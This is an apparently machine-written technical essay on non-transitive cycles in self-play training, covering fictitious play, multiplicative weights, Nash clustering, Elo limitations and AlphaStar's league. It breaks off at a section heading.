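# Non-transitive cycles in self-play training and the population methods used against them

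## Learning to play rock-paper-scissors

Self-play trains an agent against its current self or a recent copy of itself. Each new version may beat the last without the agent improving overall if the game contains a cycle, a closed chain in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first. A game with a cycle is non-transitive. One remedy is to train the agent against a population, a stored set of agents, instead of its latest version alone.

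Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game with a cycle. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the only Nash equilibrium (a strategy that no opponent beats on average) is to play each move a third of the time. A learner that starts with rock and always switches to the best response (the highest-scoring strategy) against its own latest version moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this without end. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call this training scheme vanilla self-play. They describe each scheme by how often a new policy (a version of the agent's strategy) plays each earlier one, and in vanilla self-play it plays only its immediate predecessor.

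The vanilla learner's moves average out at a third each, which matches the equilibrium only because every win pays the same. If paper's win over rock paid 2 instead of 1, the equilibrium would shift to a quarter rock, a quarter paper and a half scissors. The best response to each single move would stay the same, so the learner would still cycle evenly through the three moves. An opponent who always played paper against that even mixture would gain an average of a third of a point per round.

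### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player best-responds to the opponent's whole history, treating the frequencies of past moves as a mixed strategy. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) works out the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Both players then make the same moves, so one history describes them both. The first ten rounds are as follows.

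| Round | Move played | Counts so far (R, P, S) | Rock against the average | Paper against the average | Scissors against the average | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | paper |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | paper (tie) |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | scissors |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | scissors |
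| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 | scissors |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0 | −0.29 | 0.29 | scissors |
| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 0.13 | −0.38 | 0.25 | scissors |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 | −0.44 | 0.22 | rock (tie) |
| 10 | rock | 2, 3, 5 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.10 | rock |

The runs have lengths 1, 3 and 5, and the next is 7. Multiplying the payoffs after round 9 by nine gives the total each move would have earned against the history, which is 2 for rock, −4 for paper and 2 for scissors. During a run of rock, rock's total stays the same because rock draws with itself, while paper's rises by one point a round. Paper starts six points behind, so it needs seven rounds to get ahead. The gap is wider the next time through the cycle, so the runs keep getting longer.

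Wang's general formula gives the counts after round 9k² as 3k² − 2k rock, 3k² paper and 3k² + 2k scissors, and the lengths of the next three runs as 6k + 1, 6k + 3 and 6k + 5 rounds. At round 900, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the next three runs last 61, 63 and 65 rounds. The runs keep growing, but the history grows faster, so each run moves the frequencies less than the one before. An opponent who knows the average strategy at round 900 can win at most 20/900, or about 0.022, points per round against it. This maximum is called the strategy's exploitability, and here it shrinks roughly as 1/√t in the number of rounds t.

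Only the average strategy converges, which is called average-iterate convergence, as opposed to last-iterate convergence. The strategy at any given moment is still pure rock, paper or scissors, so an opponent who knows it can win every time. Anyone who stopped training at round 900 and kept only the latest strategy would be as easy to beat as a player who always chooses rock.

### Where the average settles, and how fast

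Robinson proved in 1951, shortly after Brown proposed fictitious play, that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If a game has many equilibria, the theorem guarantees only that the averages approach the set of equilibria, and they may keep drifting within that set. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which this drift occurs however ties are broken.

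Fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge outside zero-sum games. Shapley published the first counterexample in 1964, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*. In the version given in *fictitious play convergence*, an online tutorial, each player picks one of three options. The row player scores 1 when the two picks match, the column player scores 1 when its pick is one step ahead of the row player's (with option 1 following option 3), and all other payoffs are zero. The equilibrium is again to play each option a third of the time. If fictitious play starts from an empty history and ties go to the lowest-numbered option, the row player's successive runs on a single option last 3, 11, 28, 65 and 144 rounds. After round 107 the row player has spent 64% of its time on option 1; after round 251 it has spent 62% on option 2. In rock-paper-scissors each run is only two rounds longer than the last,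 so it becomes small relative to the whole history. In Shapley's game each run is eventually more than twice as long as the one before, so the latest run always dominates the average, which keeps cycling. The problem extends beyond this game. According to *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, fictitious play in non-zero-sum games cannot in general converge cyclically to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two options.

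The speed of convergence in zero-sum games took much longer to work out. Robinson's argument implies a bound on the error after t rounds of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. With ten moves each, the bound is t^(−1/18), so halving the error could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

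Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, each player names one of n numbers, and the row player wins a point if they match. Fictitious play converges at a rate of only t^(−1/n), but their proof needs an adversary who breaks ties in the most harmful way each round. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) that breaking ties in a fixed order restores the t^(−1/2) rate in this game. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved the same rate in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) for weighted rock-paper-scissors games with any number of moves, however ties are broken, provided both players start identically.

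Ties could still have been the only cause of the slow convergence, but Wang ruled this out with a ten-move game that has no ties after the first round and converges at t^(−1/3). Nine of the moves form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays inside one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel the progress made, as if the learner had started again. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) generalise the construction. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they build a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves that converges at t^(−1/k), so no single exponent covers all zero-sum games. These games are delicately constructed (Wang found payoffs such as −71/900 by computer search), and they limit what can be guaranteed more than they describe typical games. It is still not known which features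 of a game guarantee the fast rate.

Some of the slowness comes from moving in discrete steps. Harris showed in 1998 that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/t. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) try to recover that speed by choosing how far to move towards the best response each round. Their greedy version can get stuck on rock-paper-scissors after one step. It moves from pure rock to one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors tie as best responses. If the tie goes to paper, the best step length is zero. When they ran it on a computer, rounding errors happened to move it off this point. They then added a minimum step length to produce the same effect deliberately, and proved that this version converges at a rate of 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game.

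### Multiplicative weights

Fictitious play jumps between pure moves. A gentler rule keeps some probability on every move and shifts it a little each round. Write xₜ(i) for the probability of move i in round t, and vₜ(i) for its average payoff against the opponent's current mixture. The multiplicative-weights update, which Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, treat as one member of a large family, is

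xₜ₊₁(i) = xₜ(i) · exp(η vₜ(i)) / Zₜ

Here η is the step size and Zₜ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. In self-play the opponent uses the learner's own mixture, so rock's payoff is the share of scissors minus the share of paper, paper's is the share of rock minus the share of scissors, and scissors' is the share of paper minus the share of rock.

One might expect such small, smooth steps to settle down. They go the other way, and in rock-paper-scissors a few lines of algebra show it. Measure the distance to the equilibrium x* by the KL divergence, Dₜ = Σ x*(i) log(x*(i)/xₜ(i)), which is zero only at equilibrium. Putting the update into this formula gives

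Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = log Σ xₜ(i) exp(η vₜ(i)) − η Σ x*(i) vₜ(i)

The last sum is zero because the payoffs of the three moves against any mixture add up to zero. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never less than the average of the exponents, so the remaining term is at least η Σ xₜ(i) vₜ(i). This sum is also zero, because it is the mixture's payoff against itself. So the distance D never falls, and it rises whenever the three payoffs differ, which is everywhere except at equilibrium. For example, one step with η = 1 from 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors gives 49%, 32% and 19%, and raises D from 0.057 to 0.072.

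*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves more generally that, in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every move, play drifts away from equilibrium towards the boundary, where some moves have almost no probability. This happens even if the players use different or shrinking step sizes, and also with related learners such as gradient descent. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, the distance from equilibrium stays exactly constant and almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The two results are consistent because play with infinitely small steps follows a closed loop, and a finite step along the loop's tangent lands slightly outside it.

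The average mixture still converges. The proof uses regret, the difference between what the best single move would have earned over the whole history and what the learner earned. In self-play at a symmetric game, the learner earns exactly zero. Its regret after T rounds is therefore the total the best single move would have won, and dividing by T gives the exploitability of the average mixture. With a step size of about 1/√T, the regret of multiplicative weights grows no faster than √T, so the average mixture's exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

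*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* describes how play can spiral away from the equilibrium while its average approaches it, for gradient descent in games with two moves per player. Each lap around the equilibrium is wider than the last by a constant amount, and the time per lap grows in proportion to its width, so T rounds contain only about √T laps. Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors follows the same pattern, with each lap adding two points to the leading total and taking eighteen rounds longer than the lap before.

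### Three repairs for the last iterate

Averaged policies are awkward to deploy because of the storage and computation they require, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. Much recent work has looked for learning rules whose final strategy is itself close to equilibrium.

In a toy model of the fault, each plain update near the equilibrium adds a small step at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current position, so the motion is almost a rotation. If the step is h times the distance to the equilibrium, then by Pythagoras each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the path spirals outward.

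Extragradient methods, which go back to Korpelevich in 1976, take a trial step, look at the payoffs there, then return to the starting point and take the real step using what they found. In multiplicative form, with ∝ meaning "equal after rescaling to sum to one":

trial: x̂ₜ(i) ∝ xₜ(i) · exp(η vₜ(i))

real: xₜ₊₁(i) ∝ xₜ(i) · exp(η v̂ₜ(i)), where v̂ₜ(i) is the payoff of move i against x̂ₜ

The trial point lies further round the circle, where the direction of motion already points partly inwards. In the toy model, each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, so it shrinks by 0.99% per step at h = 0.1. Each step requires a second evaluation of payoffs, which is negligible extra work for a three-by-three table but means about twice as many games for an agent that learns payoffs by playing. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum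 Games* (2021) describes a variant with a much larger trial step and proves that its last iterate converges from a uniform start when the equilibrium is unique.

Optimism gets nearly the same effect without the second evaluation. It guesses the next payoff by assuming that the latest change will repeat itself, vₜ + (vₜ − vₜ₋₁), and steps on the guess:

xₜ₊₁(i) ∝ xₜ(i) · exp(η (2vₜ(i) − vₜ₋₁(i)))

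In a game that rotates steadily, this is a good forecast, and the toy spiral shrinks by about 1% per step. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the final strategy of this rule converges to the equilibrium when that equilibrium is unique. The rule needs to remember only the previous round's payoffs, but it can be slow. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, show that the inward pull almost disappears when play passes close to the boundary, which happens for long stretches if the equilibrium gives some move a small probability δ. Their bound on the rate contains a factor of e^(−1/δ), and they prove that no better bound is possible in the worst case. At δ = 1/3, as in rock-paper-scissors, the factor is about 0.05; at δ = 0.1 it is about 0.00005. Chen and colleagues derive a milder, polynomial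 dependence on the smallest probability for symmetric games. Their bound includes a second constant that also depends on the game, and the two results cover different games, so they do not directly contradict each other, but I would not consider it settled how slow the rule is in practice.

Regularisation changes the game instead of the step. It fixes a reference strategy, r, and charges each player β times the KL divergence between its strategy and r. Multiplicative weights on the altered payoffs becomes

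xₜ₊₁(i) ∝ xₜ(i)^(1−ηβ) · r(i)^(ηβ) · exp(η vₜ(i))

Every step now includes a small pull towards r. In the toy model the squared distance changes by a factor of (1 − hβ)² + h², which is below one as long as the step is small compared with β, so the strategy spirals in to the equilibrium of the altered game. This can be far from the original equilibrium. If the reference plays rock 80% of the time and the other moves 10% each, the final strategy with β = 1 is about 73% rock, 21% paper and 6% scissors. An opponent who always plays paper then wins 0.67 points a round, hardly less than the 0.70 available against the reference itself. With β = 0.1 the strategy is about 35% rock, 39% paper and 26% scissors, and the best opponent wins 0.09. A weaker pull is more accurate but requires smaller steps and slows convergence. A uniform reference would cause no error here, but only because uniform play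 is already the equilibrium. *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (2022) stabilises the last iterate with a different perturbation, a term modelled on mutation. All three repairs now have versions for language models.

### When the strategies are neural networks

The alternative is to keep the average strategy and find a way to store it. In rock-paper-scissors, the average is three numbers. When each strategy is a neural network, averaging the weights does not work, because there is no reason to expect that averaging the weights of a network that plays rock and one that plays paper will give a network that plays each half the time. Storing every past network and drawing one at random before each game gives exactly the right mixture, but the number of stored networks grows with training.

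Averaging the networks' action probabilities separately at each position also fails. Suppose one poker policy always folds at its first decision, and another always raises there and bluffs later. Only the second policy ever reaches the later decision. If the average gives half the weight there to the first policy's untested probabilities, the resulting player behaves in a way that neither policy, nor a random choice between them, would produce. The average has to weight each policy by how often that policy reaches the position.

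Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (2016) handles both problems by imitation. Each agent has two networks. One uses reinforcement learning on a memory of recent play to approximate a best response to the opponents' average behaviour. The other uses supervised learning to predict the moves that the agent's own best responses have made over the whole of training. Before each game the agent picks the best-response network with a small probability (0.1 in their poker experiments) and the average network otherwise, so that opponents mostly face the average, as fictitious play requires. The average network learns from a second memory, which keeps a random sample of all the moves the best-response network has made, so early play still counts. Past policies are weighted automatically at each position, because a policy that seldom reaches a position leaves few examples of what it did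 there.

In Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, neural fictitious self-play approached equilibrium where standard reinforcement-learning methods in self-play diverged. In limit Texas hold'em, it came close to the strongest programs of the time, which relied on considerable poker knowledge. Fictitious play's guarantees do not fully carry over, because the best response is approximate and always slightly out of date, and the average strategy is learned by imitating a finite sample. The method also gives the weak strategies of early training the same weight as the latest ones. DeepMind changed this in its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, which trained more often against the past opponents it still struggled to beat.

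## Board games from tic-tac-toe to Go

In rock-paper-scissors no move is better than the others, so a player has nothing to improve at. In chess and Go, a club player beats a beginner almost every time, but two club players of equal strength may have favourite openings that do well against some opponents and badly against others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the games people enjoy combine skill and style in a way that resembles a spinning top, with strategies stacked by strength and the width at each level showing how many cycles exist there. Under this hypothesis, the stack is narrow among the strongest strategies, where skill decides most games, and wide in the middle, where styles counter one another. It narrows again among the weakest because few strategies lose to all the others, and those few have to lose on purpose.

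Tic-tac-toe, chess and Go have no chance or hidden information, so each has a strategy that no opponent can beat over a pair of games with the colours swapped. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, so this strategy belongs to no cycle. This proves that there are no cycles at the highest level of skill, but it doesn't show how quickly they become rarer as play approaches that level, or how many there are at intermediate levels.

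### A cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Go strategies

Czarnecki and colleagues give a theorem for the middle that depends on how much information each player can signal to the other through its moves while either can still win. A free choice between two moves carries one bit, and one among A moves carries log₂ A bits. Rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits because the first move ends the game.

Suppose each player in a game can communicate n bits through their moves. By the theorem, for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ players (rounded down to a whole number), the game contains strategies that produce exactly those results. The proof constructs them. A player using strategy number i spells out i with their first moves, in a code that all the strategies share, and reads the opponent's number, j, from the opponent's moves. Both players then look up the result for i against j and follow an agreed sequence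 of moves that leads to it. The strategies form a cycle if each one beats all those with lower numbers, except that number 1 beats the last.

Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies. For Go, the construction splits the 361 points into two halves of 180 and leaves the centre empty. Each player fills its own half in an order that encodes its number. The 180! possible orders give about 1,094 bits, which Czarnecki and colleagues round down to 1,000. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and Black either resigns or takes the centre and wins. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In video games such as StarCraft II, one bit per action at 60 actions a second gives 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

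Czarnecki and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to play such strategies. A Go player who fills half the board in a coded order, and then resigns if a table requires it, is not trying to win. They also concede that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top shape. Nor is the theorem specific to cycles. It holds for any table, so it also guarantees 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Go strategies in a perfect ranking, with no cycle among them. It shows that a long game allows a vast number of strange strategies, but a learner may never encounter any of them.

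They reply that learning algorithms do not share human habits. An algorithm that only has to beat its current opponents may find a strategy that is weak against everyone else. They cite the tricks that human players found against OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. They also recalculated the tic-tac-toe bound for players that search up to nine moves ahead. Deeper search leaves a player fewer free choices to signal with, so the guaranteed cycle shortens rapidly. That fits the hypothesis, but a shorter guaranteed cycle does not prove that the actual cycles are shorter.

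### Nash clustering

Looking for the shape in a sample of agents requires separating strength from cycles. Nash clustering first finds the Nash equilibrium of the table of results between agents. Every agent that the equilibrium plays with positive probability goes into the first cluster. The procedure then removes those agents, solves the smaller table, and repeats until none are left. Five agents are enough to show how it works (1 means the row agent beats the column agent).

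| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A beats all the others, so the first equilibrium is A alone. Among the remaining four, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, and the equilibrium gives each of these three probability 1/3. E scores −1/3 on average against this mixture, so it is excluded and forms the last cluster by itself. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which is the spinning-top shape on a very small scale.

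The ranking applies to whole clusters, and individual agents can break it, as E does by beating B. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that an earlier cluster at least breaks even against a later one when both sides play their equilibrium mixtures, a measure called relative population performance. E's win over B also creates a second cycle, in which E beats B, B beats C and C beats E. Cluster size doesn't reflect this cycle, because E is in a cluster by itself.

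Cluster size can also overstate cycling. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so either of them, or any mixture of the two, is an equilibrium. The method chooses the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, so it puts both players in the cluster although they form no cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may make clusters larger than necessary.

### How large a population needs to be

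The five agents also show why a learner might need more than one opponent. Suppose each training step adds the weakest agent that beats the current population on average, and drops the oldest member. Let the number of wins in the table measure strength. If the population starts as B alone, the next agent is E, which beats B and has only one win. C or D can follow, and from either of them training returns to B. A never appears, because some agent weaker than A always beats the current one. If the population instead starts with B and E, with B the older, training adds D, C and then A, where it stops.

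A population of two is enough here. More generally, once a population contains a whole Nash cluster, any agent that beats every member must come from a stronger cluster. In the table, only A beats B, C and D. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a convergence result for an idealised game made of layers, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If each new agent beats the whole population, a population as large as the widest layer is always enough, and a smaller one is enough if training starts above that layer. The required size is hard to work out for a real game, because it means going through the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game.

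"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested its hypothesis on samples of agents from nine games. Eight were board games: Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Hex on a 3×3 board, Quoridor on two small boards, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. Standard search programs, run with different search depths and random seeds, provided 2,000 agents for each board game, including some that searched for ways to lose. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game. The ninth game was StarCraft II, where the data were the results of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar.

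In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle. The researchers then trained populations as in the example above, starting from the weakest agents in each sample. Small populations cycled, while larger ones reached higher strength before settling into a cycle. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training converged to the strongest agent in almost every experiment.

Three artificial games behaved differently. In the disc game, where each agent is a point in a circle and the angle between two points decides who wins, no population size stopped the cycling. In a purely transitive game, where each agent has a single rating, a population of one was enough. In Colonel Blotto, two players each secretly divide 10 units among 5 fields, the larger force takes each field, and whoever takes more fields wins. Its clusters kept getting larger as skill increased. Reordering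 the fields doesn't change the game, so the best players have to mix over every rearrangement of a good allocation.

The results suggest why plain self-play has worked for some board-game programs. A program that starts by imitating human experts, or that searches ahead before every move, begins in the upper part of the spinning top, where a small population covers the remaining cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues use this to explain why projects with weaker starting points needed more elaborate training schemes. They assume, without direct evidence, that each project found roughly the best agent possible.

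The way the agents were sampled explains part of the spinning top shape. The board games show the top's lower point because the researchers added agents that try to lose. AlphaStar's agents never try to lose, yet their results also have a lower point. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute this to later agents having trained to beat the early ones, which never had a chance to adapt. They would expect only the upper cone if the agents were sampled evenly.

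A wide middle can also come from chance. Random games, in which each agent has a random strength and each pair of agents has a random advantage one way or the other, also look like spinning tops. Most of the agents have middling strength, so most of the accidental cycles occur there. Seeing the shape in a sample is therefore weak evidence that the game has many rival styles at medium strength.

### Human chess and Xiangqi

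Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that all the agents in the nine-game experiment were artificial. A chess program with its search cut short plays at the level of a weak human but makes different moves. They instead drew on over one billion records of human games from the online servers Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 games for each month.

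Both servers give players Elo-style ratings. Each rating is a single number, and a player who leads by d points has a predicted winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. The payoff between two bands was the average result of the games between them, with both colours counted equally. They measured the size of the Nash clusters and counted the cycles of length three through each band.

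Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020. No cluster was much larger than 50 bands, and in the same kind of training experiment as before, populations of 50 or more converged. Most players are also rated between 1300 and 1700, and many complain of being stuck there. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the cycles may be one cause, because a player has to learn to counter many different styles to move up.

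The finding that cycles occur mainly at middle ratings is hard to accept as it stands because of how the table was built. Where two rating bands had no games between them, the table uses the result that the rating formula predicts, and that formula cannot produce a cycle. Very weak and very strong players are rare, so these gaps are probably most common at the two ends. Cycles would then appear mainly in the middle, where most players are, whatever the true structure of the game. Each band also averages over the styles of its players, so a cycle between bands shows that some group did better than even against a slightly higher-rated group, not that one opening counters another.

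In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using over 10,000 human games from the website PlayOK. They too found the largest clusters at middling ratings, but they had much less data. Even 50 rating bands would make 1,225 pairings, with about eight games each, and the rating formula again fills the gaps.

The researchers also looked for cycles directly in self-play by training a Xiangqi version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by self-play and search. They played three successive checkpoints, labelled black, red and blue, against one another. Black beat red 62% of the time, and red beat blue 54% of the time. The text names red as the winner of the third pairing, with 63%, but that would contradict the first result. If blue beat black instead, the three results form a cycle. Each pair played at least 100 games.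 If they played only 100, a player would score 54% or better against an equal opponent about one time in four, so red's win over blue, and therefore the cycle, could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues then trained their own program, JiangJun, with policy-space response oracles, which train each new agent against an equilibrium mixture of earlier ones. They used AlphaZero training to look for an opponent that could beat JiangJun. This opponent won 8.41% of its games, compared with 25.53% for the equivalent opponent against the standard AlphaZero program. The lower figure is at most indirect evidence that the population removed a cycle, because JiangJun was also the stronger player, beating the standard program 85% of the time, and stronger players can be harder to beat for reasons unrelated to cycles.

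### Transitive but not additive

Elo ratings can predict results badly even in a game without cycles, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) explain in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. A game is transitive if, whenever one agent beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Elo also needs the margins to add up, so that the first agent's margin over the third equals its margin over the second plus the second's margin over the third. These margins are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing.

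Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 in 60% of games and agent 3 also in 60%, while agent 2 beats agent 3 in 95%. There is no cycle, and the ranking is clearly 1, 2, 3. In log-odds, agent 1 leads agent 2 by 0.41 and agent 2 leads agent 3 by 2.94. Elo ratings assume that these margins add up, so agent 1 would lead agent 3 by 3.35 and win about 97% of their games, not 60%. Even the best-fitting Elo ratings therefore cannot match all three win rates.

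| Match | Actual chance that the first agent wins | Chance under the best-fitting Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 60% | 44% |
| 1 against 3 | 60% | 76% |
| 2 against 3 | 95% | 79% |

Agent 2's fitted rating is about 39 points higher than agent 1's, although agent 1 usually beats it. Elo ratings fitted to equal numbers of games always rank agents by total wins, and agent 2 beats agent 3 so often that its total is higher than agent 1's. A developer who kept only the highest-rated checkpoint would discard an agent that usually beats it.

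Bertrand and colleagues fix this by giving each agent a second number, its consistency, and multiplying the difference in two agents' strengths by both their consistencies. In the example, strengths of 2.94, 1.47 and 0 with consistencies of 0.14, 2 and 1 reproduce all three results. Agent 1 is the strongest but erratic, so its games are all close to even. The same two numbers can also describe a cycle if consistency may be negative. Any table of results, expressed in log-odds, is a sum of such pieces, at most one of which is transitive. Bertrand and colleagues class a game as transitive when its largest piece is transitive.

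By that standard, Go and StarCraft II are transitive in the same tables that Czarnecki and colleagues used, while Blotto and a simplified poker are cyclic. The findings are compatible because a game can have a dominant transitive component and still contain many smaller cycles. The new ratings predicted held-out results better than Elo on average across all those tables, with the largest gains in the cyclic games. The gain was much smaller on human StarCraft II results.

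The analysis of human chess used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the fitted game was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournament results looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 meetings. The chess result is consistent with Sanjaya and colleagues, whose cycles peak at ratings between 1300 and 1700, because a spinning top should be narrow among players this strong. It also gives a reason to distrust cycles in sparse data, since the transitive pattern became clear only when each pair had played many games. But the strict filter could also hide cycles, because a cycle can appear in the data only if all its members have played one another, and few groups of three players have met that often.

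These studies sample search programs, league agents or people, and every sample leaves out most of the strategies that a game allows. In Go, researchers later trained adversaries that beat one of the strongest programs but lose to human amateurs, whom that program beats, so the cycle includes players of very different strength.

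## AlphaStar's league in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings, usually in about ten minutes. Each chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors. Immortals beat Stalkers but cannot fire at aircraft, so flying Void Rays beat them. Stalkers can fire at aircraft and beat Void Rays. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and a new kind of army takes minutes to build, so they often have to commit to an army before they know what their opponent is building.

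An agent that trains only against itself can follow this loop, and by the time Immortals return it may have forgotten how to beat them. DeepMind also describes a second problem, in which the agent concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve and drops the rest, which then look worse than they are because it plays them badly. Fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against an equal mixture of all its past versions, protects against forgetting, but DeepMind found that it did not produce strong agents.

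### Main agents and exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents. Each starts as a copy of a network that imitates human games. From time to time, the league stores a copy of each agent, called a player, that no longer learns but stays available as an opponent. Three of the twelve are main agents, one for each race, which DeepMind wanted as the end result. The other nine are exploiters, used to find weaknesses.

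| Agent | Number | Opponents | When the league stores a copy | Return to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all stored players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their earlier copies when it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
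| League exploiter | 6 | All stored players | When it beats every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

AlphaStar took about eleven hours to train for 2 billion steps. If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, the 15% of its games reserved for them go to self-play.

A main exploiter only needs to beat the current main agents, so it can rely on a trick that a prepared opponent would easily stop. Once the league stores a copy of the exploiter, the main agents have to keep beating that copy, while the exploiter restarts and searches for another trick. League exploiters search for strategies that no stored player can beat. No main exploiter trains against them, so they can also rely on narrow strategies.

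### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Policy-space response oracles choose training opponents by solving for an equilibrium among the stored agents. The league uses a simpler rule based on win rates, called prioritised fictitious self-play. If agent A beats stored player B in a fraction x(B) of their games, it meets B next with probability

P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C))

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the players that A finds hardest to beat, more strongly as p increases. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours players near A's own level. Main exploiters use it when they practise on earlier copies, as do main agents that are struggling. With three past opponents and p = 2, the shares are as follows.

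| Opponent | A's win rate | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share with x(1 − x) | Share in fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 18% | 33% |
| C | 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| D | 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 32% | 33% |

The difference matters most when only one opponent can exploit a weakness. Suppose A wins 90% of its games against each of 99 past players and always loses to one exploiter. In fictitious self-play, A plays the exploiter in 1% of its games, and losing all of them lowers its average win rate by less than one percentage point. With the default weighting and p = 2, the exploiter has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have a combined weight of 0.99, so A plays the exploiter in about half its games.

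Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as an approximation to maximising an agent's worst result against any opponent, whereas fictitious self-play maximises its average result. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this helps when only one network will be deployed. Against a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, every strategy averages zero, so training doesn't change an agent that mostly plays rock. Prioritised sampling matches that agent mostly with paper players, so it learns to play rock less. If it learns in small steps, draws count as half a win, and the pool stays fixed, it settles at playing each move a third of the time. In the league, however, the pool keeps growing, and the convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't cover the weighted mixture.

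### Testing the parts of the league

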